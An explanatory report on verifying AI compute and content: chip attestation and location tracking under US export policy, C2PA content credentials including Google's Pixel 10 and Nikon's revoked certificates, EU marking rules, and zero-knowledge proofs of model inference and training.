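AI providers log the region that handled each request, and Ansari rates that kind of monitoring as deployable today. The logs are weaker evidence than attestation because they record where the provider sent a request, not a signed measurement of where the chip was.

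The ratings are judgements, mostly by one person. For the September study, a second rater independently scored seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two. "Deployable" means only that the underlying technology is in commercial use. Ansari found no inference mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Whether commercial attestation systems can be adapted to verify treaties depends largely on the opponent they must withstand. Gloria Z argues that customers' demand for privacy gives companies a reason to pay for attestation, open their software to audit and fix flaws. Regulators could then add a checklist to these existing systems. But the cloud industry mostly worries about dishonest administrators, whereas a government breaking a treaty may own the chips, employ specialists to open them and have influence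 over the manufacturer. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little by defending its chat service against such a government.

Ansari replies that treaty hardware need not be unbreakable. Opening and altering thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical even for a government, and inspectors could look for damage. A weakness inserted during design or manufacturing is a more serious danger because it would affect a whole production run.

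In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that wipes its secrets and disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The second processor would sit on the data path in and out of the AI chip, so it could attest to the chip's location, the computing power used in training or the result of a safety test. They ask for $30 million over three years to produce a mature prototype, with open designs that outside experts could inspect.

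Even if a prototype succeeds, widespread use would take years. According to an estimate in the April study, developing on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. The plan also depends on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips. If China or others build their own supply in the meantime, there will be chips without the controls.

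### Location checks in US law and NVIDIA's software

Verifying chip location has advanced faster than the other uses because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. In May 2025, lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to set rules for keeping track of advanced AI chips sent abroad, either by checking where they are or by monitoring inventories.

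In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Foster has nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account.

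The Chip Security Act might not lead to any cryptographic attestation. The March committee text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical security measures, including periodic inspections of the place where the chips are supposed to be. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that were feasible on the day the bill became law. That wording favours software for existing chips over new circuits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections at regular intervals would give smugglers time to prepare, and prefers surprise visits like those nuclear inspectors make.

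By July 2026 members of Congress were trying to attach the bill and two other controls on chip technology to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed from a lawmaker on 3 December. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) also reports his support. The defence bill had not yet become law.

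NVIDIA has meanwhile begun to require location checks from some customers. Its Fleet Intelligence service uses a small program on each server to collect data on the GPUs' temperature, power use and health. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that the service became generally available in May 2026, free to owners of NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre chips. The program can also use NVIDIA's attestation software to check a GPU's integrity. daily.dev's summary, *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, lists only Blackwell and Vera Rubin as supporting that check. If that list is complete, the older Hopper chips, including the H100, get monitoring but no integrity check.

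The service was originally optional, and *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) pointed out that this would limit its use against smuggling. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the rule as part of a wider effort to comply with export controls.

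NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their locations from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). NVIDIA had not said when it would start requiring emerging overseas cloud providers to track GPU locations.

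Accuracy to within twenty miles requires precise timing, because light travels that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond. That accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, which is what export officials mostly need, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

The requirement will probably work best on companies that intend to obey it. A smuggler has no reason to install the program, and a chip that stops reporting may be stolen, broken or in storage. Investigators could still ask about the chips that were not reporting, provided that they knew who had bought each one.

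### Settings that a measurement can miss

A genuine, up-to-date attestation report can still omit important settings. Programs often read settings when they start, such as whether to keep a copy of each conversation. If the chip hashes the program but not the settings, a service that records every message will produce the same measurement as one that records none.

Trail of Bits, a security company, stressed this problem in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, according to Gloria Z. The measurement has to include every option that affects how the service handles data, including feature switches and instructions given to a program at launch. Gloria Z thinks such omissions are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail. An attacker could exploit one without breaking the hash function or the chip.

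The same gap could undermine a rule on computing power. Suppose the approved software can log every job but has a setting that turns logging off. An inspector who compared only the program's hash would see a match whether logging was on or off.

A launch measurement also provides little evidence of what happens after launch. A safety filter may be present on the machine but never run, or an attacker who gains control of the kernel may change files after the chip has measured them. Tinfoil's boot program reduces the first risk by enforcing the measured configuration before the service starts. A stripped-down operating system reduces the second, though an attacker could still get in through a flaw in the remaining kernel.

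Hashing a model requires similar care. If a developer hashes a model's weights and then reduces their precision while loading them, the hash corresponds to a slightly different model from the one that answers users. A careless method might also leave out the order of the weights to avoid revealing the model's design, in which case two models that behave differently could share a hash.

Even if the measurement covers everything, somebody still has to decide whether the software is acceptable. Attestation can show that a machine started version 4.2 of a program, but inspectors have to read and test the code to find out whether it counts computing power correctly and whether its safety filter catches dangerous requests.

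### One virtual machine and the rest of the data centre

An attestation report for a confidential virtual machine describes only that virtual machine, not what else the hardware is doing. The data centre's operator controls the hypervisor and can use it to start a second virtual machine with a different model and no logging. Because the hardware isolates the two from each other, the approved virtual machine cannot observe the second, and its report remains correct.

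A small hidden share can be enough to break a treaty. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Its total capacity is 10^19 operations a second, so an undeclared 1% provides 10^17. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has a strict threshold of 10^24 operations. The hidden work would reach it in

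10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds,

or about 115 days. Gloria Z rounds this to 100 and calls it a rough estimate. The sum assumes that the chips work at full speed throughout, which real training runs rarely manage, so a real violation would take longer.

The time depends on the threshold and the size of the data centre as much as on the hidden share. The same 1% would take more than three years to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. In a data centre with 100,000 such GPUs, 1% of capacity would reach 10^24 operations in under 12 days. To keep the operator of the original data centre from reaching 10^24 within a year, inspectors would have to be sure that undeclared work used less than about 0.3% of capacity.

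Violators could also divide the work among several sites. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a developer could in theory split the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, into 58 pieces of 10^22 operations each. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest training runs.

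Requiring every chip in a data centre to attest would narrow the gap, but inspectors would also need to know how much of each chip's time the approved software used. Counters on the H100 already record operations and memory use, but they were built for finding faults, and operators can access them through the firmware. They also conflict with the purpose of an enclave, since researchers have shown that detailed performance counts can reveal secrets from inside a confidential virtual machine. Inspectors who measure a chip's activity more closely may therefore learn more about the private work on it.

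Surprise challenges might reveal less. An inspector could ask a GPU to do a quick calculation with the weights of the model it is supposed to be running. If those weights were not already in its memory, it could not answer in time. A chip that passed would have less memory free for a hidden job, though it might still have some unused computing time. Gloria Z would combine these challenges with monitoring of power and network traffic and with reruns of declared work, but notes that nobody has a settled design for limiting undeclared computing tightly enough, even in a data centre known to inspectors.

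## Signing keys and trust lists in content provenance

The information a newspaper reader needs to check a photograph's provenance has to travel with the file or be easy to find from it, and the signing keys have to belong to companies that strangers have some reason to trust. The reader can't request new evidence from the camera, which may be on another continent. The picture may also be five years old, and several programs may have edited it since. By contrast, an inspector who asks a chip for an attestation report can check it within seconds and request another if something looks wrong.

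### One photograph, from capture to checking

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials, the camera builds a record called a manifest. C2PA divides the manifest into assertions, a claim and a claim signature.

Assertions are statements about the picture. The format has 20 standard ones, and toolmakers can add their own. Every record must include an assertion that lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hard-binding assertion, which usually holds a hash of the image data. The camera may also add the time, the place and the exposure settings. Cameras have long stored such details as EXIF data, which anyone can change without leaving a trace.

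The claim lists a hash of each assertion, and the camera signs the claim. For a record with two assertions, *A* and *B*:

*A* contains H(image)

claim = H(*A*), H(*B*)

signature = Sign(*k*, claim)

Here *k* is the camera's private key. If a forger alters one pixel, the image no longer matches the hash in *A*. If the forger updates *A* to match, the hash of *A* no longer matches the one in the claim. Updating the claim invalidates the signature, and the forger cannot make a new one without *k*.

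Next, the camera or its software sends a hash to a time-stamping authority and gets back a time stamp. If the camera's certificate expires in 2027, a reader in 2030 can use the time stamp to confirm that the camera signed the picture before the certificate expired. A photographer with no internet connection can add a time stamp later, if the certificate is still valid. C2PA also recommends that the record include evidence that the certificate authority had not revoked the certificate when the camera used it.

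At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture. The editing program checks the camera's record and stores the result of that check in a new record, which names the original photograph as an "ingredient". It lists the crop as an action, hashes the cropped image and signs the new record with its own key. Part of another photograph pasted into the picture would also be an ingredient, as would a prompt typed into an AI tool.

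Readers can't always repeat the editing program's check. C2PA's *FAQs* explain that a full check of an ingredient requires the ingredient's own data. If the newspaper publishes only the crop, a reader can confirm that the program recorded a successful check of the original, but has to trust that the program checked it properly.

To check the published picture, a verifier has to:

1. Find the record, usually inside the file.
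2. Hash the image and compare the result with the hard binding.
3. Confirm that the assertions match the claim and that the signature fits it.
4. Trace the signer's certificate to an authority on the trust list.
5. Use the time stamp to confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Time-stamping authorities have a separate trust list.
6. Confirm that the certificate authority has not revoked the certificate.

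Hashing and checking the signature require only the file and some computation. The rest of the validation depends on organisations that maintain trust lists and publish revocations, and on software that consults them.

### Who gets a certificate

A website's certificate shows that its holder controls the site, but not that the holder's camera or image-editing program can be trusted. C2PA therefore created its own trust list in January 2024 and later added a conformance programme to decide which products qualify.

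Anyone may write software that produces Content Credentials without paying a licence fee or joining C2PA. But a company that wants a certificate from an authority on the trust list must submit its product for evaluation and sign a legal agreement. C2PA then adds the product to a public list. According to C2PA, the evaluation programme also covers software that checks Content Credentials and the certificate authorities. The authorities set their own fees, which may depend on the level of security the company wants to prove.

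C2PA calls these assurance levels. The evidence for a level includes a review of the product's design. The device may also have to supply fresh evidence when it requests a certificate, such as a hardware-backed attestation report. The authority then writes the assurance level into the certificate, where any verifier can read it. A news agency could require a higher level for war photographs than for weather photographs.

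The certificate identifies a product, not a photographer. To protect privacy, C2PA's core format has no way to attribute a picture to a person or organisation, although some groups are developing extensions that add one. News organisations often need more than product identification, and camera makers have begun to sell them systems that provide it. Canon (2026) announced a system for newsrooms that issues certificates, applies trusted time stamps and checks a picture's history. It was due to launch in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026 and supports two cameras, the EOS R1 and the EOS R5 Mark II.

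Before the conformance programme existed, C2PA kept an interim trust list so that its public checking website, Verify, would not show pictures from unknown signers as valid. C2PA stopped adding and updating entries on 1 January 2026. Certificates already on the list work until they expire. A picture signed before its certificate expired stays valid, but only under what C2PA calls the legacy trust model. No tool should trust a picture signed after its certificate expired.

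The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe and others founded in 2019, documents open-source tools for Content Credentials. Its page *Trust lists* explains that checking software may consult both lists during the transition but must show which one a picture relies on. Software makers may also ignore the interim list, so two properly working checkers can disagree about the same older photograph. When the group wrote that page, after the freeze, Verify still used only the interim list, so it could have shown a picture from a newly certified camera as having an unknown signer.

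### Google's Pixel 10

It is hard to keep a signing key secure on a phone, because the owner can install other software. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* how Google tried to solve this problem on the Pixel 10. Google's system is the clearest example of content provenance that depends on hardware attestation, which compute inspectors hope to use on data centres.

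The Pixel's Titan M2 security chip generates the signing keys and stores them. The chip has a certification for strong resistance to attempts to extract keys or tamper with them. Before the phone can use a key, it must get a certificate from Google's certificate authority, which first asks for an attestation report. The report lets the authority check that:

- the request comes from a real phone and not from a program imitating one;
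- the phone started up securely with a certified version of Android;
- its operating system and firmware have recent security updates;
- the app asking for the certificate is the registered camera app;
- the security chip itself created the key.

If the authority finds everything in order, it issues the certificate, and the camera app can sign a photograph. The Pixel Camera app achieved Assurance Level 2 through this process, the highest level C2PA had defined by September 2025. At the time, phone apps could reach this level only on Android.

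People who view the photograph see a certificate but not the attestation report, so they rely on Google to have checked the phone before issuing the certificate. They can check the photograph without knowing anything about Android's security, but they cannot find out whether Google checked the phone properly.

Attestation also lets Google issue certificates without asking photographers who they are. A certificate authority must reject fraudulent requests, usually by making people log in to an account, but this would have given Google a record linking each user to their certificates. The attestation report shows that a genuine app on a genuine phone made the request, but not whose phone it is. Google also promises not to log IP addresses or other information that could connect a certificate to a user.

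Signing many pictures with the same key creates another privacy problem. Suppose someone posts holiday photographs under their own name and a picture of police violence anonymously. If the same key signed both, anyone could tell from the matching public keys that the pictures came from the same phone. The Pixel therefore uses each key and certificate for only one picture.

This privacy probably makes it harder to recover from a failure. If a Pixel were signing fakes, Google could revoke the certificate on each known fake, but the design would stop it from finding that phone's other pictures.

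The phone also acts as its own time-stamping authority, because it may be offline and unable to reach an outside one. It keeps a clock in a protected part of the processor, separate from the clock that the user can set. The protected clock synchronises with a trusted source whenever the phone is online and keeps running offline, but only while the phone has power. The phone signs the time as soon as the user takes a picture.

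Google's design covers only JPEG photographs. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that any claim the phone produces depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system. Google also fills nearly every role in the design. It designed the processor, the security chip, the operating system and the camera app, and it runs the certificate authority and the clock. NVIDIA would have a similar position in a data centre if inspectors relied on its attestation services.

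A security chip can stop a thief from copying a signing key, but it will sign whatever the approved app sends it. If a fault in the app or the camera lets the wrong picture through, the chip will still give that picture a valid signature.

### The Nikon revocation

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update for its Z6 III camera that introduced the Nikon Authenticity Service, aimed mainly at news organisations and others who need highly trustworthy pictures. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign an image it had not captured. Horshack later produced a validly signed but entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

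Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. It later revoked every certificate it had issued, as reported in Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. This invalidated the credentials on genuine photographs as well as fakes, and Nikon told customers that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

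Neither the suspension nor the revocation took full effect at once. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension stopped Nikon from issuing certificates to more cameras, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until it next connected to Nikon's online service. According to a Nikon manual, a camera that has not reconnected since a revocation still displays its certificate as valid.

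Outside checking tools also went on accepting the falsified images, because they could check for revocation but did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, the images correctly failed. Nikon could not change the default because other people maintained the tools, so Horshack asked the developers of one widely used program to change it. *Photo news*, a column from the German technology publisher heise, also reported that other checking sites still accepted the images.

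Time stamps make the problem harder. The Content Authenticity Initiative explains that a time stamp lets a checker confirm that a signature was made while the certificate was valid, even if the authority has since revoked it, so the checker need not look up the certificate's status online. This works for an honest photograph whose certificate the authority later revokes, but it would also let through a fake time-stamped in the first week of Nikon's service. The Nikon fault existed from the day the service began, and Nikon had not yet revoked anything that week.

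The practical damage was probably small. Heise's columnist points out that few people used Content Credentials and that the full extent of the fault took weeks to become known, which left little opportunity for fakes to spread. The columnist suggests that camera makers test each other's new firmware for such gaps, even if that delays a launch. Nikon promised to announce the service's return on its Imaging Cloud website, but no such announcement had appeared in news coverage by early December 2026.

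The pug picture had an intact hash, a real signature and a certificate that Nikon had properly issued. Its only false part was the assertion that the camera had captured the scene, which a valid signature does not prove. C2PA's FAQ page states that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which it calls infeasible. This fairly describes forging a signature, but Horshack did not need to forge one.

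Camera makers can add checks on what is in front of the lens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can test, for still pictures only, whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen. The test does not detect staged scenes or photographs captioned with the wrong location, because their subjects are also three-dimensional.

Editors therefore still need to use judgement. Heise's columnist argues that a picture of the US president means little from an unknown person in a remote village, and much more from an established agency photographer outside the White House. But C2PA's core format does not record who took a picture, so an editor needs the agency's records or one of the extensions to tell the two apart.

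### Why signed records need watermarks

For most pictures online, the record is more likely to be lost than forged. Social media sites routinely resize and compress uploaded pictures. This changes the file's data, even if the picture looks the same, so the old hash no longer matches. A site that supported Content Credentials could sign a new record describing the change, but many sites drop the record instead.

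C2PA puts a second link to the record in the picture itself, so that a verifier can recover the record if a site removes it. The link is an invisible watermark, a pattern of small changes to the pixels that software can detect but people normally can't see. The watermark carries an identifier, which the verifier can use to fetch a copy of the record from an online store called a manifest repository. Because the watermark changes the image, a program must add it before computing the hard binding.

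If the picture has no watermark, the verifier can instead calculate a fingerprint from how the picture looks and search the repository for a close match. Unlike a hash, the fingerprint stays nearly the same after resizing or compression. Two similar photographs may have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person look at the result before relying on it.

Both methods depend on someone keeping the copies. C2PA runs no central repository, and each repository's operator can set its own privacy policy. A lookup can reveal information to the service, since some services require the verifier to send the whole picture. Others need only the identifier, which the verifier's own computer can extract.

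A signed record can hold a detailed history and is very hard to alter unnoticed, but anyone can delete it. A watermark complements the record because it can survive when the file changes, though it holds far less information. C2PA supports proprietary and open-source watermarks from many suppliers and gives each method a unique name so that a verifier can tell which detector to use.

### The EU code of practice

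The European Union's guidance on AI-generated content includes this pairing. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to put machine-detectable marks on the images, audio, video and text their systems generate. On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that the code generally requires several layers of marking because no single technique is good enough yet.

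The code's two core measures are signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The metadata must record whether AI generated or altered the content, and the provider must sign and time-stamp the metadata. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, considers it the only technology that fits the description (IPTC, 2026). Fingerprinting or logging, in which a provider keeps a database of what its system has produced, is optional.

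The law firm Freshfields lists two exceptions that need only one layer of marking: AI systems built into closed physical products, and free-form text, which has nowhere to put metadata. Providers must watermark text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, so a chatbot's two-sentence answer can go out with neither metadata nor a watermark.

The duty to mark content took effect in two stages during 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the dates:

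| AI system | Marking duty applies from |
|---|---|
| Placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Placed on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The later date comes from a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and both dates have now passed. Providers do not have to mark content already in circulation before 2 August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), although the Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible.

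Providers must meet the legal duty, but they may do so without signing the code, which is voluntary. Signing does not guarantee compliance. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Google supports the EU's code, although its engineers have criticised labelling only AI-generated content. Lynch and Hanna cite research on the "implied truth effect": when people see labels on some AI-generated pictures, they wrongly assume that unlabelled pictures are real. They would rather distinguish media that carry proof of how they were made from media that do not, which is why the Pixel signs ordinary photographs as well as AI-edited ones. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented the code as consistent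 with Google's work on C2PA and on SynthID, its own watermark. The two approaches can coexist because the same format can record that a picture came from a camera or from an image generator. But the EU's marking duty covers only the generator, and most genuine photographs still carry no such proof.

AI providers who sign the code agree to keep existing marks, where technically feasible, when their systems transform someone else's content, and to forbid users from removing marks. The code does less about social media platforms that strip the records, and only encourages them to preserve metadata. Slaughter and May finds no clear answer in the code about who would be liable if someone removed the marks from a deepfake and spread it widely.

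Checking for watermarks is also laborious. Signatories must offer a way to detect their own marks, usually for free, but each detector covers only that provider's systems. IPTC notes that fact-checkers have had to upload a suspect picture by hand to one company's checker after another. Providers have until 2 February 2027 under the code to fix this, with either a common standard that sends each query to the right detector or a readable signpost in the content that names the detector to use.

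## Zero-knowledge proofs about models, training and media

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it, and anyone can check the proof with a calculation. Such proofs could remove the need to trust the chip maker when relying on an attestation report, or the program that checked the original when relying on the Content Credential of a cropped photograph. For example, a company could prove that a model with secret weights scored 85% on a test, and a newspaper could prove that its picture is a crop of a signed original without publishing the original.

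Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out the properties that such a proof needs:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can produce a proof that an honest verifier accepts. (This is a technical term and has nothing to do with whether a record is complete.)
- Soundness: a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing more.

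Most systems for AI also aim for succinctness, which means that checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation.

### From a neural network to a proof

Take a "network" that does one multiplication and one addition, *y* = *wx* + *b*. The company's secret weights are *w* = 3 and *b* = 5. A user sends *x* = 4 and gets back *y* = 17. The proof takes five steps:

1. The company publishes a commitment to *w* and *b*.
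2. It writes the computation as constraints, which are equations that must all hold: *t* = *w* × *x* and *y* = *t* + *b*.
3. It fills in every value, including the intermediate result *t* = 12. Cryptographers call the secret values the witness.
4. It produces a proof that it knows values that satisfy both equations and match the commitment.
5. The user checks the proof against the commitment, the 4 and the 17.

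If the company claimed an answer of 20, the second equation would require *t* = 15 and the first would require *t* = 12. No values that match the commitment would satisfy both.

The user cannot work out the weights from this one answer, because *w* = 2 and *b* = 9 would also give 17. But if the user sends *x* = 5 and gets 20, the difference between the answers reveals that *w* is 3, even though the proof itself leaks nothing.

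A real model has billions of such equations, so the verifier needs a shortcut. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual one, sumcheck. It suits neural networks because each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a long sum. Suppose the prover has committed to four terms, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims they add up to 17.

1. The prover adds each pair, which gives 8 and 9, and sends the straight line that runs from 8 to 9, *g*(*X*) = 8 + *X*. The verifier confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 17.
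2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and calculates *g*(5) = 13. The prover extends the lines from 3 to 2 and from 5 to 7 by the same amount, which gives −2 and 15. The claim is now that these two numbers add up to 13.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say 2. The line from −2 to 15 has the value 32 there. The verifier asks the prover to open the commitment at this one blended point and checks that the value is 32.

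A prover who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false line, such as 8 + 2*X*. Two different lines meet at most once, so the false line gives the wrong value for almost every random number the verifier might choose. The error then carries through to the final opening. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In practice, the prover derives the "random" numbers by hashing its earlier messages, so that anyone can check the same proof.

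The intermediate values in these rounds reveal a little about the data. A zero-knowledge system has to mask them, but some of the fastest systems do not yet do so.

### Why proofs are slow

AI chips use floating-point numbers, while proof systems use exact whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Chips round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

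Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove the converted version. They must also show that no intermediate result grows too large for the prime, because an equation can hold for the remainders but be false for the numbers themselves. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2^31, while one sum in a large model can reach 2^29.

Some steps in a neural network, such as exponentials and square roots, take many multiplications and additions to express. The prover instead uses a table that lists every allowed input with its correct output, and proves that each pair it used appears in the table. A long text can require hundreds of billions of these lookups.

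The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time. GPUs are fast at AI because they have circuits built for low-precision arithmetic, which proof programs have mostly not used.

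*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that the length of the text affects proving time much more than the precision of the weights does, so reducing that precision helps less than one might expect.

### Proofs of test scores

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated evaluation proofs that worked for many kinds of model. The developer runs the benchmark, produces a proof for each answer and publishes the proofs with a hash of the weights, so that anyone can check the score.

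The method was practical only for tiny models. An image classifier with 19,800 parameters took 3.1 seconds to prove and 0.03 seconds to check. A language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds to prove and 2.7 seconds to check for a single token, and needed a 219-gigabyte file. A 100-token answer would have taken more than three days to prove on one machine, although separate machines could have proved different tokens in parallel.

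Liang and colleagues apply the idea to much larger models and add protection against cheating. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The auditor also decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text, how its results differ between two groups of people, or how it handles unsafe requests.

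For a text of 512 tokens, generating a proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. These times come from benchmarks of individual operations and cover only the implemented operations, so a full audit could take longer.

In outside testing, a zero-knowledge proof hides the model's weights from the tester, but the developer has to see the test questions to run the model on them. An auditor using this method would therefore need new questions for each audit. An enclave can hide both the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer.

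### Proofs of inference

In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that a 2,000-token reply would therefore take about 18 days to prove, and calls such proofs impractical for commercial use. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each new token, whereas newer systems prove the whole reply at once.

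Solberg's Sable does this for Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. On one GPU, it proved a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents, taking 41–50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40–64 times faster than zkLLM.

| System | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | One token | 2,781 s | 2.7 s |
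| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion | One pass | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | 13 billion | Main operations, 512 tokens | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which ran the system on a smaller model. All the times were measured, but on different hardware and at different security levels.

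Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Each proof is about 135 megabytes, which is manageable for an auditor but too large for a chat app to send with every reply.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a way for users to tell whether a reply came from the advertised model, and says they could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. According to Solberg, FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion per token. One H100 handles about 111 tokens per second when proving 24 texts of 1,024 tokens together, and a proof is about 19 megabytes.

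By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only the next token after a given text. A looser optional check covers every token in a reply. Neither checks the random choices a chatbot normally makes among likely words. A reply the provider cut short would still pass.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70–95 times. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, gives a similar range and explains that the baseline is the time a well-tuned server with eight H100s takes to read the text.

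A start-up called Attestable announced even faster proofs in August 2026. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports the company's figures for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 as 53 tokens per second for a single text of about 16,000 tokens and 77 for four texts of about 4,000 each. Checking took less than two-thirds of a second. The company called these alpha results. It did not name its proof system or publish a security analysis, and as of 12 August outsiders had no program they could use to repeat the test.

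Sable's results make Attestable's speeds believable. Sable's code is public, and its times for workloads of the same shape, on a different GPU and with a model of similar size, work out at 41 and 65 tokens per second. A fast prover is of little use if it can also prove false statements, and the security of Attestable's proofs is harder to judge than their speed.

Converting a model to whole numbers takes time and reduces its accuracy. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. A provider would have to serve this slightly worse model for the proofs to apply to the outputs customers get.

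Song tries to avoid the conversion. The provider runs its ordinary model, commits to a record of the computation and then proves that randomly chosen parts of the record are correct within normal rounding error. A smaller model or less precise weights would usually produce errors outside that range.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6. Song's measured results so far are mostly for small models. One proof for a 600-million-parameter model took 450 seconds.

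Another sampling method, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), was run on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only once. The June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes DeepProve, a commercial system for proving inference, as early-stage infrastructure. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove than inference because each step also works backwards through the network to calculate how to change the weights, and a large run has many steps. Xia and colleagues list measured results for a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by changing only a small add-on to the model. For models with 3–13 billion parameters, a system called VeriLoRA took 122–249 seconds to prove one step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slower rate, proving 1,000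 steps would take almost three days.

Other systems prove one property of a training run. VeriDP, for example, can show that a developer added the promised random noise to protect people whose data are in the training set. The largest model in its tests had 11.2 million parameters.

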